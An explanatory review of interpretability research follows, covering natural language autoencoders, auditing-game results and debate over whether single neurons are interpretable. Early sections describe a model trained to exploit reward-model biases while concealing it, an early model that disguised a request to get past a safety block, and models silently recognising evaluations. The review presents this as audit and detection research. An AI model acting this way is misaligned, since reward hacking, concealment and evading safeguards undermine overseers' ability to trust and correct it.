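In an auditing game, the auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. Samuel Marks and others trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for this purpose in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this model and uses it again. The model's hidden aim is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their mistakes.

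Its developers first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover the motive behind these behaviors, not just notice individual ones.

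In earlier experiments with AI agents as auditors, an agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but the agents failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. This dependence on training data also limits the argument that SAEs help researchers discover new concepts, because an SAE can probably suggest a concept no researcher has thought of only if the concept was common enough in its training data to get a feature.

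### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, have no fixed list of features. They pass the activation vector through a written description. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the vector h and writes an explanation z. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the vector:

h → z → ĥ

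L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The loss is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but text replaces the sparse code. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h comes from. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces one token's vector, and its input never includes the original text.

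The two models learn together. The reconstructor learns to predict h from the explanation by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it chooses discrete words, and gradients can't pass back through those choices. If two explanations of the same vector lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first.

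This loss does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%. To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased explanations, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

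NLAs have already helped researchers find an unexpected fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, as though the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

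The team also changed the model's behaviour by editing explanations. They returned to the rhyme in which Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit", this time with Opus 4.6. In the explanation at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them gave a steering direction:

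Δ = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

With enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Still, the result is evidence that the explanation captured something that affected the output.

### How NLAs did in the auditing game

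Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the auditing game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on general data that did not include the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that agents without access to the model's training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

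The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea that connects them, known reward-model biases. The NLA could describe a habit as an example of these biases, but it did not help the agents find significantly more habits.

Part of this advantage may come from the NLA's verbalizer, which started as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious Oxford study. The SAE had no comparable source of that knowledge. A developer auditing its own model could also make such a copy, so the advantage is realistic. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of features.

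The choice of layer also mattered. The team used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual habits but not reward models. In a real audit, an auditor would not know in advance which layer to use.

Searching the training data can also be more effective than either tool. Agents that could search only the original training text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA gave these agents no further benefit. It did help agents with access to all the training data, which did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training.

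### Free text against a fixed dictionary

A description can express how concepts relate. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt saying that even numbers earn a reward and a user message asking for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. An SAE might show active features for rewards and even numbers, but the explanation stated that even numbers were rewarded. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often.

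The greater freedom also lets the verbalizer invent things. Its explanation of the rabbit poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Its explanation of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Anthropic calls this the most important limitation of NLAs. Readers can check such claims against the text, but they cannot do the same for claims about what the model intends or suspects.

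A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it might draw conclusions that the studied model never drew. It also doesn't show which part of the vector led to a statement. An SAE is less likely to add conclusions of its own, because it computes each feature's activation with a simple calculation on the vector. The feature's label may be wrong, but researchers can test it on thousands of other texts.

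Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that help readers decide when to trust an explanation. General themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this effect was too inconsistent to judge individual claims. They recommend checking important findings with other methods. In one case, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out a sum before a calculator tool returned a different answer. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

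More training may not solve the problem. In the Anthropic study, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. As a remedy, Chen proposes Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor models the range of vectors that would fit the explanation instead of predicting a single vector.

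A one-dimensional example shows why this could help. Suppose one explanation fits the values −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the ordinary loss can't distinguish them, but a model of the whole distribution can. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported detail.

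In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use several layers and tokens at once, and made other changes that reduced false claims. They tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show when a hint had misled a model, and expose information that a model had made up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell.

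NLAs also require a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs need only simple calculations for each token, so they are much better suited to monitoring large amounts of text.

### In audits of new models

Anthropic has used these methods to examine new models before release, and publishes some of the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany a model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes rare incidents in which early versions of the model broke rules. In one, a safety system blocked the model from starting a program with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Features associated with concealment,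 strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such incidents.

Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware their actions were deceptive, even when their written reasoning left this unclear. The features are useful evidence, but a feature labelled "concealment" might also fire when a model merely reads or thinks about concealment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the researchers also used gradients to identify the features that affected the output.

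Audits must also consider whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In the NLA study, explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, where it never voiced this suspicion. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude's website. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the NLA's readings, as one would expect if they track the model's suspicion. Because the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, they are best used for comparisons. In a test involving blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly.

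By June 2026, Anthropic was using different tools to look for known problems and unknown ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes probes for problems chosen in advance, such as dishonesty and cheating on training tasks. Anthropic ran these probes on every transcript during most of the later stage of training, but never used their scores directly as a training signal. For more open-ended investigation of individual transcripts, it gave a Claude-based agent several interpretability tools, and the agent mainly used an NLA.

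## Were single neurons interpretable after all?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that single neurons in current language models are much easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, at least when the neurons fire strongly. If so, dictionaries solve a smaller problem than researchers thought when they stopped focusing on neurons. Critics mainly question whether this holds for weaker activations and other types of model, and whether interpretable neurons are enough to explain complex behaviour.

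### Two poles in one neuron

Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two templates instead of one. If g is the residual vector's match with the first template and u its match with the second, the activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, so the first template works as a gate. The second match, u, can be positive or negative, and so can the activation. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the residual stream. If u is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount.

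Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe them separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that, at strong activations, the positive pole responds to the sum of the two templates and the negative pole to their difference. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so a neuron can look polysemantic just because someone has treated its two poles as one. But GPT-2 XL's neurons have no gate, so this can't explain OpenAI's poor results from 2023.

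### Circuits made of neurons

Much of the renewed interest began at Transluce, a research lab where Choi and colleagues published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. A language model wrote descriptions in batches of 20, and the team kept the one in each batch that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. On a sample of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones.

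*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published by a Transluce team in November 2025, repeats the subject-verb agreement test on which Marks and colleagues had found feature circuits to be far smaller than neuron circuits. Two changes closed the gap. The first was to use the neurons' own activations instead of the entries of the MLP's output vector, which mixes all the neurons together. This alone made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

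The second change was RelP, a different way of estimating each neuron's effect. Like an attribution graph, it freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts, and it needs one backward pass instead of the ten the team used for integrated gradients. It also corrects for multiplication inside gated neurons. If two factors, 3 and 2, produce 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves these credits so that they add up to the real output. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

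The team also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital", which match the groups Anthropic had found in Claude. Because they chose the 23 by hand, the match is weaker evidence than the results of changing the neurons' activations. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals, and changing any other group except "state" also changed the answer in line with that group's role. In most of a set of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

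### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the evidence that led them away from neurons.

Part of that evidence came from the image model Inception v1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector fed into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

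Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none of the original's. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would instead expect more neurons in the smaller networks to mix unrelated concepts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons to be a worse basis than principal components in AlexNet, but AlexNet is even older than Inception v1, so its neurons may have had the same architectural problems.

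Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends it step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looks only at the finished neuron sees two unrelated patterns, although each step was small.

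From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. Around 7% do two related things, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores an activation. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 on the *Titanic*, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. Only the *Titanic* counts with a cutoff of 5, but all three count with a cutoff of 1, and judges could then differ on whether the neuron does three things or one broad thing.

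A generous judge can find a link between almost any two topics, so the 90% figure is hard to evaluate by itself. It is also hard to compare with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's study found interpretable by its most generous measure, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron does.

### Can descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour?

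Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in November for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and setting the other 92.2% to zero. The language model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a loss of 2, this would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small change for removing so many activations, though Gao and colleagues showed in their work on GPT-4 that even a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute.

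Next, the team grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" by its role in the model's circuits, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and how its output affected later ones. Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest, such as a neuron that mainly responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic. But it judges a neuron mainly by its function, so texts on different topics can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

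AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that the test could undo.
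- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% score is the least impressive of these results, because random text makes the test easy, as it does for feature labels. Simulation is a harder test. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of this, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006. The results on newly written texts are also good evidence, since the descriptions from OpenAI's study had often failed on new sentences. These findings apply mainly to the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range of values, where the team found neurons have most of their influence.

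### Looking at what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (23 November 2026), Shone, a member of Anthropic's Fellows Program, and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, examined neurons through their outputs. A neuron may fire on many kinds of text, but it always contributes a multiple of the same output vector, w. Shone and Dunlap interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

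The J-lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who use it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a small change to the residual vector in layer ℓ would change the final residual vector, and averages this over many tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

score of token t = u_t · (J_ℓ w)

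Here u_t is the vocabulary vector for token t. Comparing w with u_t directly would ignore the later layers, whereas J_ℓ includes their average effect. But this average can hide differences between texts. If a neuron's output raises the score for "coffee" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the J-lens shows no effect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens also add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved J++ lens takes a separate average for each cluster of similar activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor results.

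Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output does one thing. The Transluce description covers only the inputs and omits "John". The 1% figure includes only concepts that a neuron adds together, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons respond to a single concept.

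They also answered two other objections to interpreting single neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Although they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, most of these neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

A fixed output vector can have different effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. These vectors were trained to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may behave more simply. Still, the results are a reason to test neurons, and a dictionary's decoder directions, at the strengths they normally reach.

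Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, their J-lens readings and the texts that activated them most, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. SAE features had also done worse than trained classifiers at detecting known concepts.

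Neurons are also easy to compare before and after finetuning, because each one keeps its place in the network. Such comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had trained into test models. They also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge only hide it.

### How many neurons does a model need?

The 92.2% result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, looking in each for the smallest share of neurons that would keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family of dense models (models without experts), this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose with model size in every dense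 family.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is a forum post by a new group, so the figures need replication, but the Gemma figures are consistent with each other. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, and 36 × 21.5 / 37.9 is about 20. The finding is about how many jobs the model performs at once, so it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. The circuit for one answer can still be much smaller, as the 257 neurons in the Dallas example show.

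The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out part of the model when they calculated that they kept 7.8% of neurons. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and the original test left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12%, which is still low compared with the dense models.

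Neurons may look more interpretable in mixture-of-experts models than in other models. For example, a neuron might fire on "python" in both computer code and texts about snakes if it received both. If the router sends only the code to this neuron's expert, the neuron never receives the snake texts and looks specialised. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore seems to come from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

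Whether the router or the neuron supplies the selectivity may not matter for explaining a mixture-of-experts model, but it does for extending the result to dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference grows when the router chooses fewer experts. Limiting how many neurons can be active seems to have a similar effect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained this way, whose neuron descriptions let a judge classify texts with an accuracy of 0.866. This was 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss, which implies that the dense model scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cammarata, however, considers dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally readable, and the 90% estimate comes from a dense model. inneratom-ai plans to test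 that estimate in a labelling study.

Even a complete set of correct descriptions might not explain what a model does. Every logic gate in a computer has a simple, known function, but you can't learn how a program works from a list of gates. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another forum post, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Descriptions of neurons and of dictionary features should both meet this standard, because a description that works on ordinary web text might fail on these inputs, which matter most for anticipating unexpected behaviour.

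### A comparison that favours dictionaries

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, a paper from the EACL conference, measured how well single units separate concepts. For each unit, they compared the distribution of its activations across k concepts, such as the 14 topics of a dataset called DBpedia:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

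JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. A unit with the same activation distribution for every concept scores 0, and one whose distributions never overlap scores 1. For example, if a unit is either on or off, and is on for every coffee text and half of the tea texts, the combined entropy is 0.81 bits and the average is 0.5. The JSD is therefore 0.31, and the separability is its square root, about 0.56.

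On DBpedia, the original units in Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.405, while SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features averaged 0.621 and 0.680. SAE features also made it easier to remove one concept without disturbing others. When Fereidouni and colleagues weakened activations in proportion to how typical they were of the target concept, SAE features gave more selective results in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features had no advantage, doing better in only 19 of 40.

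However, the paper's "neurons" are entries of the hidden state vector, not units in an MLP. There was little reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything, so the result doesn't count against Cammarata or Transluce. The measure may also favour SAEs. It gives a unit a perfect score if all its activations belong to one concept, which is more likely by chance if the unit rarely fires.

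### Neurons and features side by side

Shabalin and Piotrowski make a fairer comparison, between transcoder features and the strongest neuron poles in the same layer. In the 13 open transcoders they studied, many features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations, so researchers who use transcoders there are often studying single neurons without knowing it.

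Unlike feature dictionaries, neurons need no extra training, because they are already part of the model. They still need descriptions, though, and since each neuron's positive and negative activations are described separately, even Llama 3.1 8B has over 900,000 units to describe.

Neurons are also more stable than dictionary features. Everyone who studies a given model finds the same neurons, whereas a dictionary's features can change with the random seed used to train it. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features reappeared with another seed, and nearly half of these were copies of neurons. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neuron poles.

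All the neurons together reproduce the MLP's output exactly, without error nodes. But there are too many to read, and keeping only the strongest introduces an error. With only the strongest neurons, the model's predictions were further from the original's than with transcoders. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single matrix to correct the MLP's output, the predictions were closer than with transcoders, although the reconstruction was still worse. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, more of the output could be traced back to the prompt with Gemma Scope transcoders than with neurons, but this was not true of another type of transcoder. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, while SAEs can describe attention outputs and the residual stream as well.

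Context-dependence is a problem for neurons as well as features, since attention can change the activations of both. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by the surrounding text. Neurons also lack the clear threshold that most dictionaries have, so a researcher must decide which activations to count. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked a language model to sort texts by the unit they activate, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but clearly worse across the full range.

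Some new methods try to separate the meanings that remain mixed. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activating texts and describes each group separately. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use no texts in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They rotate a neuron's weight vector until it scores very highly on a few vocabulary words and near zero on the rest, a pattern they found typical of neurons with a single meaning.

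Dictionaries do best against neurons when the measure is how few units it takes to express a specific concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. The same was true of the best neuron for almost none of the phrases. In a large mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

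A smaller example suggests that the two approaches could work together, with the dictionary helping to explain the neurons instead of replacing them. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22, none specific to the colour. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons each, including some that respond only to red. On the tokens where such a feature fires, a neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its activations in unrelated uses.
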